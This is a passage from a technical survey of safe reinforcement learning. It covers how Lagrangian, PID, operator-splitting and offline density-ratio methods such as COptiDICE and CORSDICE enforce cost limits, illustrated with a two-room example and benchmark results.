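From round 19 the pattern repeats every three rounds, and no round produces a policy near the cap. With α = 0.01 the multiplier stays within 0.005 of the correct value, but the policy still jumps between 0 and 0.9. A multiplier of exactly 1 would not help either, because the agent would then be indifferent between policies.

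This is consistent with the strong duality result (zero duality gap) of Paternain and colleagues. Their result shows that replacing the cap with a price loses no value, and that the best permitted policy is among those that are optimal at the right price. Other policies that are optimal at that price may still violate the cap, and so may the last iterate. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) point out in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that recovering a policy from the optimal prices is generally no easier than solving the original problem.

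Qin and colleagues prove that their loop converges when the objective, written as a minimisation, is strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least some amount μ in every direction. Expected reward is linear in occupancy and has no curvature, so they suggest adding some in such cases. In the two-room example, subtracting 0.05·d(L)² from the objective gives each multiplier λ between 0.91 and 1 a single best occupancy, (1−λ)/0.1. With α = 0.1, the loop reaches a multiplier of 0.96 and an occupancy of 0.4, then settles at a multiplier of 0.97 and an occupancy of exactly 0.3.

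The convergence theorem requires the multiplier step size α to be at most the curvature μ, so weaker curvature requires smaller steps. If each round of training leaves an error of ε in the objective, the final multipliers can be off by an amount proportional to √(ε/μ). Stronger curvature makes the loop more stable but can change which policy is best. In the two-room example, the cap fixes the answer at 0.3 regardless of the curvature, but in a larger MDP the curvature term can change where the agent spends its permitted time.

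### What should be averaged?

In each repeating cycle of three rounds, the agent spends 0.9 of its time in L in one round and none in the other two. The average occupancy is ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0 = 0.3, exactly the cap. Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods concern this kind of average. Junyu Zhang's algorithm for cautious reinforcement learning also returns the policy recovered from an averaged occupancy measure.

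Averaging the policies themselves can give a very different result. Suppose the policy from the rounds with no time in L never moves there from C, but would stay in L if it found itself there. This can easily happen with a neural network that learned to stay in L when the price was low, because it no longer visits L and so gets no data to correct the habit. Averaging its action probabilities with those of the other policy, in the same proportions, gives a probability of 1/3 of moving from C to L and a probability of 1 of staying. The formula for d(L) then gives

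d(L) = 0.3 / (1 + 0.3 − 0.9) = 0.75,

which is two and a half times the cap. The average occupancy instead leads to the settler, which moves from C to L with probability only 1/21.

In deep reinforcement learning, the program usually has a sequence of networks and no table of occupancies to average. Grontas and colleagues note that averaging the parameters of nonlinear networks is not a workable substitute. An operator could instead save many networks and choose one at random at the start of each run. This reproduces the average occupancy over many runs, but, as with the earlier coin toss between deterministic policies, someone who deploys a robot once gets a single policy that may exceed the limit.

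### Damping the oscillation

Practical algorithms usually update the policy and the multiplier λ together in small steps, rather than training the policy to completion for each value of λ. Suppose the learner could adjust d(L) directly, adding 0.1(1−λ) to d(L) and 0.1(d(L) − 0.3) to λ at each update. When d(L) is above the cap of 0.3, λ rises, and it keeps rising until d(L) has fallen back to the cap. By then λ is above 1, so d(L) continues to fall and overshoots. The two values circle the solution, d(L) = 0.3 and λ = 1. One full turn takes about 63 updates and ends 37% further from the solution than it began.

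Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel (2020) treated the oscillation as a control engineering problem. The ordinary multiplier is the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control. Their PID method adds a proportional term for the current violation and a derivative term for how fast the cost is rising. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the agent drops below. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe PID as stabilising the multiplier but requiring extra tuning.

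Optimistic methods use twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, which anticipates where the other variable is heading. For a learner that starts at d(L) = 0.4 and a price of 1, a distance of 0.1 from the solution, the methods compare as follows:

| Update rule | Distance after 63 updates |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.137 |
| Optimistic | 0.073 |
| Ordinary, plus a proportional term with weight 1 | 0.007 |

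Under the last two rules, the iterates themselves converge to the solution, so they don't need to be averaged. But these figures are for exact gradients and a learner that controls occupancy directly. If the learner retrains fully after every change to the multiplier, PID cannot help, because no multiplier makes an occupancy of 0.3 the only optimum.

An augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty on violations, gives a single best occupancy in each round. With a penalty weight of 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the best occupancies in the first three rounds are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the multiplier reaches 1 and stays there. The slope of the penalty depends on the current occupancy, so a standard algorithm has to update the adjusted reward in small steps, as with the pseudo-rewards described earlier.

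*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian method to tasks with a separate constraint for every state, where a neural network represents the multipliers. According to its abstract, existing stabilisation methods were designed for a single multiplier and are inadequate for such a network. The quadratic penalty compensates for delays in the multiplier updates. The paper proves that the multipliers converge and reports better safety and returns than earlier methods. It also reports that the multipliers indicate which states are risky.

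Regularising the multiplier λ also stops the oscillation but shifts the solution. If we add (ε/2)λ² to the Lagrangian to discourage large multipliers, and subtract (ε/2)·d(L)² to add curvature, the saddle point moves to d(L) = (0.3+ε)/(1+ε²). With ε = 0.1 the agent spends 0.396 of its time in L, well over the cap of 0.3, and with ε = 0.01 it spends 0.31. The method may therefore converge smoothly to a slightly unsafe policy, so the designer has to set the cap lower to compensate.

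Another option is to update the occupancies directly, without a separate policy. In 2025, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* proposed a stochastic primal-dual method for the occupancy LP and reported near-optimal returns and less sensitivity to tuning than standard baselines.

### Steering to the limit without a multiplier

Fan and colleagues remove the learned multiplier. They first prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds the cost limit, then every optimal permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were below the limit, mixing a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy into its own would raise the reward and still keep the cost within the limit.

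Their update has two parts. The first follows the reward gradient after removing the component that would change the cost. The second moves the policy along the cost gradient, down if the cost is above its limit and up if it is below. In the two-room example, reward and cost are the same function, so the first part is zero and the second moves d(L) to 0.3 from either side. Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the gap between the cost and its limit goes to zero. On a navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, their method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

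Aiming for the limit is risky when the cost estimate contains errors, because roughly half of the errors then put the true cost over the limit. The approach also assumes that a higher cost allows a higher reward. If the best unconstrained policy is already below the limit, the second part of the update still pushes the cost up towards it, although this does not increase the reward.

### Operator splitting

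Grontas and colleagues obtain a last iterate that converges without adding a permanent penalty to the problem. Their method, for MDPs with known transition probabilities, handles the flow constraints and the safety limits in separate steps. It keeps an auxiliary vector w, and each round it

1. finds the occupancy measure d that maximises reward minus ‖d − w‖²/(2σ), subject only to the flow constraints,
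2. finds the point z closest to 2d − w that meets the safety limits, ignoring the flow constraints, and
3. adds z − d to w.

The first step solves an MDP with a quadratic penalty, which gives it a single solution. When d and z are equal, they satisfy both sets of constraints, and w stops changing.

If we treat d(L) as the only unknown, with σ = 0.1 and starting from w = 0, the first three rounds give d(L) = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and then nothing changes. The difference between d and w, divided by σ, is 1, which is the Lagrange multiplier from before. The penalty keeps d close to w, which prevents the jump to 0.9, but it does not bias the final answer because w moves too.

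When no policy can meet a limit, the method shows how much the designer would have to relax it. Under the earlier impossible cap of d(C) ≤ 0.05, w drifts forever, as an ordinary multiplier does, but by exactly 0.05 per round, which is the amount of relaxation needed. Meanwhile, d(L) settles at 0.9, the value that comes closest to meeting the cap. In a 25-by-25 grid world with obstacles, Grontas and colleagues required a combination of safety and speed that no policy could achieve. The resulting policy mostly avoided the obstacles, but still headed for the destination if it ended up nearby.

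The method took 11 seconds on random MDPs with 5,000 states, 10 actions, 10 linear limits and many possible next states. A primal-dual method took 86 seconds, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 757 seconds. Gurobi found slightly better solutions and was faster on problems with 100 states. Grontas and colleagues' default stopping rule accepts violations of about 0.0001, which is negligible for a cap of 0.3 but nearly three times the cap of 0.000037 derived earlier for a 1% chance of entering an unsafe set. They reduced the tolerance for their own tightest limits.

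### Keeping the multiplier running after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the oscillation. They give a simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy, so they add the multiplier to the state, train a policy for all values of the multiplier, and keep updating the multiplier while the agent operates.

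In the two-room example, suppose the agent adds 0.07 to its multiplier for each step in L and subtracts 0.03 for each step in C. It chooses L next when the multiplier is below 1 and C when it is above 1. If the multiplier starts just below 1, the agent soon repeats a ten-step pattern with three steps in L. Its long-term share of time in L is 30% in every run, whereas choosing between saved networks meets the cap only on average over runs.

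Each step adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) to the multiplier for L and 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) for C. As long as the multiplier is never reset to zero, its total change over T steps is 0.1·T times the difference between the actual share of L and 0.3. If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, that difference must shrink in proportion to 1/T.

The guarantee applies to the long-run share of time spent in L. An agent whose multiplier starts at 0 would first spend 15 steps in L, which make up 0.71 of its discounted time at γ = 0.9, so it would break a discounted cap of 0.3. The deployed agent also needs a reliable cost signal. If its sensor stops registering time in L, the multiplier keeps falling and the agent never leaves L.

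### A safety margin for estimation errors

A method that converges to the limit will often end up slightly violating it. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tighten every limit by a margin κ during training. Their algorithm adds a multiplier for each safety constraint to Junyu Zhang's primal-dual method and needs the same kind of simulator.

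The margin κ has to cover two errors. The averaged occupancy may exceed the limit, and the recovered policy's true occupancy may differ from the average, as in Junyu Zhang's method. Both errors shrink as the number of samples T grows, so κ can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. If some policy meets every limit with slack φ, the margin lowers normalised reward by at most κ/φ. With the cap of 0.3, κ = 0.03 and φ = 0.3, the agent aims for 0.27 and loses 0.03 in reward, which is within the bound of 0.1.

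Bai and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed loss of reward. The best earlier method of this type with zero violation needed a number that grows as 1/ε⁵, though it did not use a simulator. Halving the allowed loss multiplies the samples by about 4 instead of 32. In tests on a random MDP, a grid world and a queue, each with 100 independent runs, the margin improved the constraint values and slightly reduced the reward. In the queue, training ended slightly outside the limits without the margin and within them when it was used.

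"Zero violation" here refers to an average over the algorithm's random draws. A single training run could still produce a policy that exceeds the cap if other runs stay far enough below it. A designer deploying a single policy would need a larger margin or a separate test.

### Violations during training

Most of these guarantees concern the finished policy. In the basic loop, the multipliers start at zero, so the agent begins by ignoring the limits. In the two-room example, it spends 0.9 of its time in L for the first 17 rounds. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations early in training and leave preventing them to future work. Starting with a high multiplier delays the first violation but does not prevent it. With a starting value of 2, the agent stays in C for 34 rounds and then returns to the same three-round pattern.

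The measured violation also depends on whether safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Once the pattern begins, occupancy of L averages exactly 0.3, so a total that allows offsetting shows no violation. Counting only the excess gives 0.6 every third round, or 0.2 per round on average.

To stay within the limits from the first episode, the learner needs a policy that it already knows to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a method that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the safe policy and a new one. Let b be the budget, β the safe policy's known cost, and w a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If w is above b, the learner picks the safe policy with probability

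(w − b)/(w − β).

This keeps the expected cost at or below b even if the new policy's true cost is as high as the pessimistic estimate w. In the two-room example, with b = 0.3 and w = 0.9, the learner can try the new policy in a third of episodes if the safe policy never enters L, but in only 14% if the safe policy has d(L) = 0.2. As estimates improve, w falls towards the new policy's true cost, and the learner can use good new policies more often.

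A small initial margin therefore slows learning. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first uses its limited room for exploration to find a safer policy, with at least half of the largest possible margin, and then uses that policy as its fallback. Let m be the initial margin and m* the largest possible one. Over T episodes, the total loss relative to the best fixed safe policy grows as √T/m* + 1/(m·m*), ignoring logarithms and the size of the MDP. Earlier methods had √T/m as the leading term. In the two-room example with a starting policy at 0.2, m is 0.1 and m* is 0.3, so the leading term is a third of what it was in those methods. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, m and m*.

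The guarantee covers the expected cost of each episode, averaged over the coin toss as well. An episode in which the coin selects the new policy can go well over budget. This may be acceptable for energy use but not for collisions.

Li and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by estimating rewards optimistically, which encourages exploration, and costs pessimistically, which keeps exploration safe. After exploring once, one version of their algorithm can compute a safe policy for any weighting of several goals without returning to the environment.

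### Safer policies leave less evidence of danger

A learner also needs to see some violations to know where the danger is. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this makes perfect safety hard to reach. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the learner's estimates of danger get worse and the policy may become less safe again.

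Their measure of danger is F(s) = E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already violating a constraint and 0 if it never will. They bound the expected relative error of an estimate from K sample runs by

|ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, which raises μ. Yang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it also raises σ.

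In the two-room example, any step in L counts as a violation. When the agent starts from C, F equals the chance that it enters L before the episode ends.

| Chance of moving from C to L at each step | F(C) | Standard error with 100 runs, relative to F |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (visitor) | 0.75 | 2% |
| 1/21 (settler) | 0.30 | 9% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.009 | 72% |

The relative error does grow as the agent becomes safer. The theorem's bound grows far faster, from 0.12 for the visitor to about 43 for the settler, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The absolute error in the last row is only about 0.006, which would not matter for a limit of 0.3 but would for a limit of 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the agent eventually commits a violation, so it does not apply to a perfectly safe policy.

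Yang and colleagues address this by training a second policy to find violations while staying close to the first. They call it the "dual policy", but it is unrelated to the dual of a linear program. When more than 95% of recent states appear safe, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the algorithm reweights those samples to reflect what the first policy would do.

They tested this on 14 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks, and the agent's costs still spiked late in training. With the second policy, the data contained about ten times as many violations in most tasks, and the estimates of danger were more accurate in the four tasks where they measured accuracy. The method had the lowest average cost of the nine they compared and close to the highest return. They intend it for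 simulators, where deliberate violations do no harm, so the agent learns only about dangers that the simulator includes.

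## Can safety constraints be enforced from logged data alone?

Many systems have no accurate simulator for training, but a hospital or a vehicle fleet may have years of records. The learner then has to use those records to find a policy that keeps within a safety limit, without trying out any policy.

Density ratios seem well suited to enforcing safety constraints from logged data. As in Nachum and Dai's method, multiplying each logged cost by its ratio w(s,a) and averaging the results gives the expected cost of a policy that has never been run. The usual alternative is to train a policy, a multiplier, and separate value networks for reward and cost together, but errors in one can destabilise the others.

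Accuracy matters more for costs than for rewards. As Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE*, a learner can improve a policy as long as its reward estimates rank the actions correctly, but enforcing a cost limit depends on the estimated value itself. Underestimating every reward by 20% doesn't change which policy is best, but underestimating every cost by 20% makes a policy that is in danger 37.5% of the time appear to be in danger only 30% of the time.

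### COptiDICE and its upper bound on cost

COptiDICE solves the dual-V problem with a cost budget. Its first version compared the estimated cost with the budget, and the resulting policies often went over budget when Jongmin Lee and colleagues ran them. The final version uses a pessimistic estimate, the highest cost that a small reweighting of the log could produce. The reweighted log must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original, and the ratios must still satisfy the flow constraints. With a multiplier τ for the first condition and χ(s) for the second, the bound is the smallest value, over τ ≥ 0 and χ, of

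τ ln E[exp(X/τ)] + τε,
where X = w(s,a)[c(s,a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)] + (1−γ)χ(s₀),

and E averages over logged steps and starting states s₀.

The bound adds proportionally more to rare dangers. If every ratio is 1 and we ignore the flow constraints, setting ε = 0.01 raises an estimated share of 0.3 to 0.366 and one of 0.01 to 0.027. For an earlier method, CoinDICE, a suitable ε provably gives a valid confidence bound for a given policy as the log grows. But COptiDICE chooses its policy with the same log that it uses to estimate the cost, so in practice ε is a setting to tune.

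Jongmin Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small random CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. Their baseline estimated the transition probabilities from the log and solved the constrained linear program for the estimated model. With small logs, it exceeded the limit badly. Staying close to the log helped when the logging policy's cost was 0.09, but when that cost was 0.11, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit. On simulated robots, the upper bound again reduced violations, and the policies earned more reward than plain imitation of the log.

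COptiDICE did much worse in later tests. The DSRL benchmark supplies recorded data for simulated robots and cars. It divides each policy's cost by the limit, so a score below 1 is safe. When Kim and colleagues ran COptiDICE on 38 DSRL tasks, it scored below 1 on only 12. On one task, where a car drives in circles, its cost was six times the limit. On several others, its results nearly matched those of plain imitation of the whole log. On PointButton2, for example, both had a reward of 0.26, with costs of 1.61 and 1.62, which suggests that the learned ratios had hardly changed the agent's behaviour.

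### Why semi-gradients break the cost estimate

COptiDICE extends OptiDICE, which performs poorly on many large continuous problems. On one set of recorded data for a hopping robot, OptiDICE scored 20.0, while Kim and colleagues' semi-gradient version, SemiDICE, scored 73.8. But they also show that using the same semi-gradient in COptiDICE makes the cost estimate wrong.

The slope of the dual-V objective with respect to V(s) is

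(1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) − Σₐ d(s,a), where d = w·d_D.

Setting this slope to zero gives the flow constraint for s. The flow constraints therefore hold at the minimum only if training follows the full gradient. A semi-gradient treats the next state's value as a constant, which deletes the middle term. Semi-gradient methods also replace the starting term with the log's own state distribution. The condition at the minimum becomes

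d_D(s) − Σₐ d_D(s,a) w(s,a) = 0, or equivalently Σₐ π_D(a|s) w(s,a) = 1.

The second form holds in each state separately, so w is now a ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). Multiplying d_D by this ratio changes how the agent acts in each state but keeps the time spent in each state the same as in the log. Xu and colleagues independently reached the same result for unconstrained problems.

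Kim and colleagues attribute the fault to the semi-gradient rather than to the new starting term. If the log satisfies the flow constraints, then (1−γ)μ(s) equals d_D(s) minus the discounted flow into s in the log. Replacing the first expression with the second therefore changes nothing until the semi-gradient drops the discounted flow.

If the cost depends only on the state, the estimated cost is the log's average cost, whatever the new policy does, because the weights in each state average to 1. In the two-room example, the trusted policy that produced the log spends 0.09 of its time in L. With the χ² divergence and α = 0.1, the semi-gradient solution chooses L with probability 0.505 at every step, so it spends 0.455 of its time there, but the estimated cost is still 0.09. Under a cap of 0.3, the multiplier falls to zero because the agent seems to be well within the limit. Under a cap of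 0.05, no policy seems to comply, so the multiplier rises forever.

The estimate from f-DVL is off by a further constant factor. Its ratios average to (1−ω)/ω in each state, where ω is the weight in its loss, so they are true action ratios only at ω = 0.5. At the settings of 0.7 and 0.8 that Sikchi and colleagues used in their main experiments, the averages are 0.43 and 0.25. In the two-room example, f-DVL would therefore estimate the time in L as 0.039 or 0.0225, again whatever the policy. The extra factor doesn't harm the policy f-DVL learns, because weighted imitation gives the same result when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. ODICE, a related method that keeps part of the next state's gradient, generally satisfies neither the flow constraints nor the action condition.

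Kim and colleagues confirmed this on 300 random MDPs with 30 states each. OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraints. SemiDICE and f-DVL (with ω = 0.5) satisfied the action condition instead.

### CORSDICE

To fix this, CORSDICE keeps the semi-gradient and then computes the missing state ratio, w(s) = d(s)/d_D(s). Multiplying w(s) by the action ratio w(a|s) gives the density ratio needed to estimate cost.

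Once the action ratios are fixed, so is the policy, and the flow constraints have exactly one solution for w(s). To find it from samples, CORSDICE minimises Σ d_D(s) f(w(s)) subject to those constraints. The choice of f has no effect on the answer, but it gives a dual that a program can estimate from the log, much as in Nachum and Dai's method for evaluating a fixed policy. With a multiplier y(s) for each flow constraint, the dual is

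minimise over y: (1−γ) Σ μ(s) y(s) + Σ d_D(s) f*(A(s)),

where A(s) is the average of w(a|s)[γy(s′) − y(s)] over the logged actions and next states that follow s. The state ratio w(s) is then the slope of f* at A(s). Because A(s) is an average inside a convex function, a single sample would give a biased estimate, so a separate network learns A(s) by least squares.

Each training step has four parts:

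1. Update the values with the semi-gradient, using the reward r − λc.
2. Compute the action ratios from those values, then update A and y to get the state ratios.
3. Estimate the cost with the product of the two ratios, and adjust λ accordingly.
4. Train the policy to imitate the log, weighting each action by its action ratio.

In the two-room example with a cap of 0.3, the multiplier settles at about 0.42. The policy then chooses L with probability 1/3 at every step, like the earlier "visitor".

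| Choice | Share of log | Action ratio | State ratio | Product | True occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→C | 0.819 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.467 |
| C→L | 0.091 | 3.33 | 0.77 | 2.56 | 0.233 |
| L→C | 0.081 | 0.74 | 3.33 | 2.47 | 0.200 |
| L→L | 0.009 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 0.100 |

Weighting the log by the action ratios alone gives 0.09 for the time in L, while weighting by the products gives the correct 0.3. Such estimates are noisy because they rely heavily on a few recorded steps. Here, staying in L makes up 0.9% of the log but a third of the estimated cost.

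The repair cut the typical error in estimates of SemiDICE policies' returns from 90.6 to 20.7 on a hopping robot and from 111.6 to 9.2 on a walking one. DualDICE, an established estimator based on the dual-Q problem, had errors of 58.1 and 20.5 on the same two robots. These tests measured reward rather than cost, but the same ratios can be used to estimate either.

CORSDICE's average cost was below the limit in all 38 DSRL tasks. The table gives averages for the three groups of tasks and includes a baseline that imitates only the safe runs.

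| Task group | Safe imitation: reward, cost | COptiDICE: reward, cost | CORSDICE: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.35, 0.68 | 0.48, 1.78 | 0.40, 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.59, 1.47 | 0.54, 0.77 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.45, 0.18 | 0.73, 1.58 | 0.62, 0.85 |

COptiDICE earned more reward in each group, but it did so by exceeding the limits. A simple baseline that discards the unsafe runs and imitates the rest met the limit in 30 of the 38 tasks, although it earned less reward on average.

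Kim and colleagues tuned the weight of the divergence penalty and reported the highest reward among agents whose measured cost was within the limit. The comparison with other methods is fair because they had the same tuning budget. But measuring an agent's cost requires running it. The results therefore show that CORSDICE can produce a safe policy from a log, but they don't show that an operator with only the log could tell which of several trained policies was safe.

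The training and test cost limits also differ. The tests count all costs in an episode equally, whereas training discounts them with γ = 0.99. The conversion between the two limits assumes that costs occur evenly over the episode, so an agent that incurs most of its costs late will seem safer in training than it is.

### One sampled next state

A full-gradient method such as COptiDICE avoids the semi-gradient's error but keeps the single-sample bias that Nachum and Dai describe. Jongmin Lee and colleagues note that this bias disappears if transitions are deterministic.

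When transitions are random, the bias makes the sampled method treat bad luck as avoidable. Suppose an action leads to a safe room or a dangerous one with equal probability, with residuals of 0.1 and −0.7 respectively. With the χ² divergence and α = 0.1, the average residual of −0.3 gives a density ratio of 0, so the exact method drops the action. The sampled method gives a ratio of 1.5 to the steps that ended in the safe room and 0 to the rest. It therefore keeps the action at 75% of its logged frequency and calculates later occupancies as if the action always led to the safe room. In effect, the sampled loss is the dual of a different problem, in which the agent chooses its actions and can also influence where they lead.

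Semi-gradient methods avoid this bias because, like f-DVL, they first fit Q(s,a) to the average outcome.

### States with no recommended action

With some divergences, including χ², the exact solution can give a logged state zero occupancy for every action, so the policy is undefined there. Kim and colleagues show a grid on which OptiDICE leaves several squares without an action. Existing methods either choose an action uniformly at random in such states or skip them when training the policy.

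A safety limit makes this problem worse, because it pushes the occupancy of dangerous states towards zero. In the two-room example with a cap of zero on L, an agent that ended up in L and chose actions at random would have a 50% chance of staying there at each step, although it could leave immediately. Semi-gradient methods avoid this because their weights average to 1 in every logged state, so they can't all be zero. This may partly explain why these methods perform better in large problems.

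### Turning ratios into a policy

With continuous actions, weighted imitation adds another error, because the cost estimate describes the policy that the ratios imply, which can differ from the one the network learns. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles will centre it on an angle that steers into the obstacle. The new policy crashes even though every recorded action was safe and the estimated cost is low.

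COptiDICE reduces this risk by using a mixture of bell curves. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of CORSDICE with a diffusion model, which can represent more complicated distributions. Even a good fit leaves some error. If the network in the two-room example chooses L with probability 0.36 instead of 1/3, its occupancy of L is 0.324, which exceeds the cap of 0.3. An engineer can check for this by separately estimating the finished network's constraint cost with a method such as DualDICE.

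### Dangers that the log does not contain

If a danger never appears in the log, its estimated cost is zero however the data are reweighted. COptiDICE's upper bound on cost has the same limitation, because it only reweights recorded steps.

The log can still support a statistical guarantee if the new policy stays close to the logging policy. Suppose 3,000 independently sampled steps contain no accident. With 95% confidence, the logging policy has accidents on fewer than 0.1% of steps. If the new policy's true density ratio relative to the logging policy is at most 3 everywhere, its accident rate is below 0.3% with the same confidence. This applies the earlier cap relative to a trusted policy to a danger that nobody has yet seen. The guarantee doesn't hold for methods that control only average divergence or action ratios.

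Requiring the log to contain every danger doesn't solve the problem either. Many theorems about offline learning assume full coverage, meaning the log contains the states and actions any policy might visit. Haobo Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Efficient* that for a safety problem, this would require someone to have already behaved in every dangerous way.

### What theory guarantees under partial coverage

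Recent theorems require only partial coverage, meaning that the log covers one optimal permitted policy with a density ratio of at most C* at every state and action. In the two-room log with a cap of 0.3, C* is 3.33, because one optimal policy stays within that ratio. The "settler" has the same return but a ratio of 33 for staying in L, so a guarantee based on it would need a much larger log.

For small problems with a table of states, Fan Chen, Junyu Zhang and Wen (2022) prove the strongest safety result, in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*. Their algorithm searches only among occupancy measures whose ratio to the log is below a chosen bound, and it tightens every safety limit by a small margin. It finds a nearly optimal policy that meets all the limits with high probability. For a loss of ε in normalised reward, the number of samples it needs grows as

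N C* / ( φ² (1−γ)² ε² ),

ignoring logarithms. Here φ is the slack of a strictly safe policy that the log also covers, and N is the smaller of |S||A| and |S| plus the number of limits. N comes from the same counting argument that bounds how much an optimal policy has to randomise. With 100 states, 4 actions, one limit, γ = 0.9, C* = 10, φ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 110 million samples, up to a constant factor.

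Fan Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their lower bound depends on N, C* and ε in the same way as the upper bound, and differs from it by a factor of 1/(1−γ) and by φ. They show that without a strictly safe policy, any algorithm must sometimes violate a limit.

The algorithm needs a bound on C*, which an operator seldom knows. If the operator guesses too low, the policy may lose reward and break the limits. An adaptive version starts with a low guess and doubles it until the policy passes a safety check and the reward stops improving. The theorem assumes independent samples. If the log is one long run, the number of samples needed also grows with the square of the mixing time, which is how long the system takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

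Larger problems need functions such as neural networks instead of tables, and the theorems for them make assumptions about what those functions can represent. Haobo Zhang and colleagues cover convex objectives and constraints, including a cap on the occupancy of each unsafe state while the agent imitates an expert. They assume that one set of functions contains the optimal density ratio and that a second set can measure how far any candidate is from satisfying the flow constraints. With n samples, the loss of reward and the violation of the limit then both shrink in proportion to 1/((1−γ)√n).

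They describe this as a 1/(1−γ) improvement over earlier work, but they measure error in normalised reward, while Fan Chen and colleagues measure it in total discounted reward for their tabular result. On the same scale, the two results depend on γ in the same way. The constants in the new bound are also large. If ratios go up to 10, γ is 0.9 and the logarithmic term is 20, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.03 takes about 16 billion samples. Their algorithm also loosens the limit slightly to allow for sampling error, whereas the tabular method tightens it, so their algorithm guarantees only that any violation will be small.

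In practice the method needs far less data. Haobo Zhang and colleagues tested it on an 8-by-8 version of Frozen Lake with a cost limit of zero, using logs that mixed moves from an optimal policy with random moves. The method found a safe path even when all the moves were random. COptiDICE did well when 75% of the mixture was optimal, but with an even mixture it found a safe path in only about half the runs.

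Their algorithm also requires the policy that generated the log, or an estimate of it. Hong and Tewari (2025) remove this requirement in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. When the ratios and values must come from limited sets of functions, the Lagrangian can have false saddle points, which look like solutions but give a poor policy. Earlier work removed these by adding a penalty, but this required more data. Hong and Tewari instead assume that the set of value functions contains the true values of every policy, for the reward and for each cost, and prove that every saddle point is then optimal.

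The algorithm is "oracle-efficient", meaning it runs efficiently if standard subroutines can solve certain simpler optimisation problems. The number of samples it needs grows as (C*)²/((1−γ)²ε²), with a further term for the slack φ, and the policy may exceed each limit by about ε. Both C* and φ must be known. The algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all its training rounds, so a single draw may be unsafe. The theorem requires at least as many rounds as samples.

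None of these theorems covers CORSDICE, COptiDICE with neural networks, or f-DVL.

### Methods that do not use occupancy

Several competing methods don't use occupancy. CDT trains a sequence model on the logged data and uses it to generate actions that fit a target reward and cost. FISOR learns which states allow the agent to stay safe forever, then optimizes reward only within that set. Kim and colleagues compared both methods with the diffusion version of CORSDICE on 26 DSRL tasks with tighter limits, taking the CDT and FISOR results from the FISOR paper.

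| Task group | CDT: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost | CORSDICE with diffusion: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.50, 4.31 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.62 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.36 |
| MetaDrive driving | 0.25, 1.45 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.43, 0.23 |

Only FISOR and CORSDICE stayed within the limit in every task. CORSDICE earned more reward in two of the three groups. FISOR usually had lower costs, as expected, since it tries to avoid violations completely instead of allowing them up to a limit.

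Reachability methods such as FISOR normally can't use a cost budget, but *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends them to do so. The method adds the remaining budget δ to the state and uses the logged data to estimate Q_C(s,a), the lowest future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent maximises reward over only the actions with Q_C(s,a) ≤ δ, so the method needs no multiplier, which could oscillate. When transitions are deterministic, the budget after each step is (δ − c)/γ, where c is the step's cost and γ is the discount factor.

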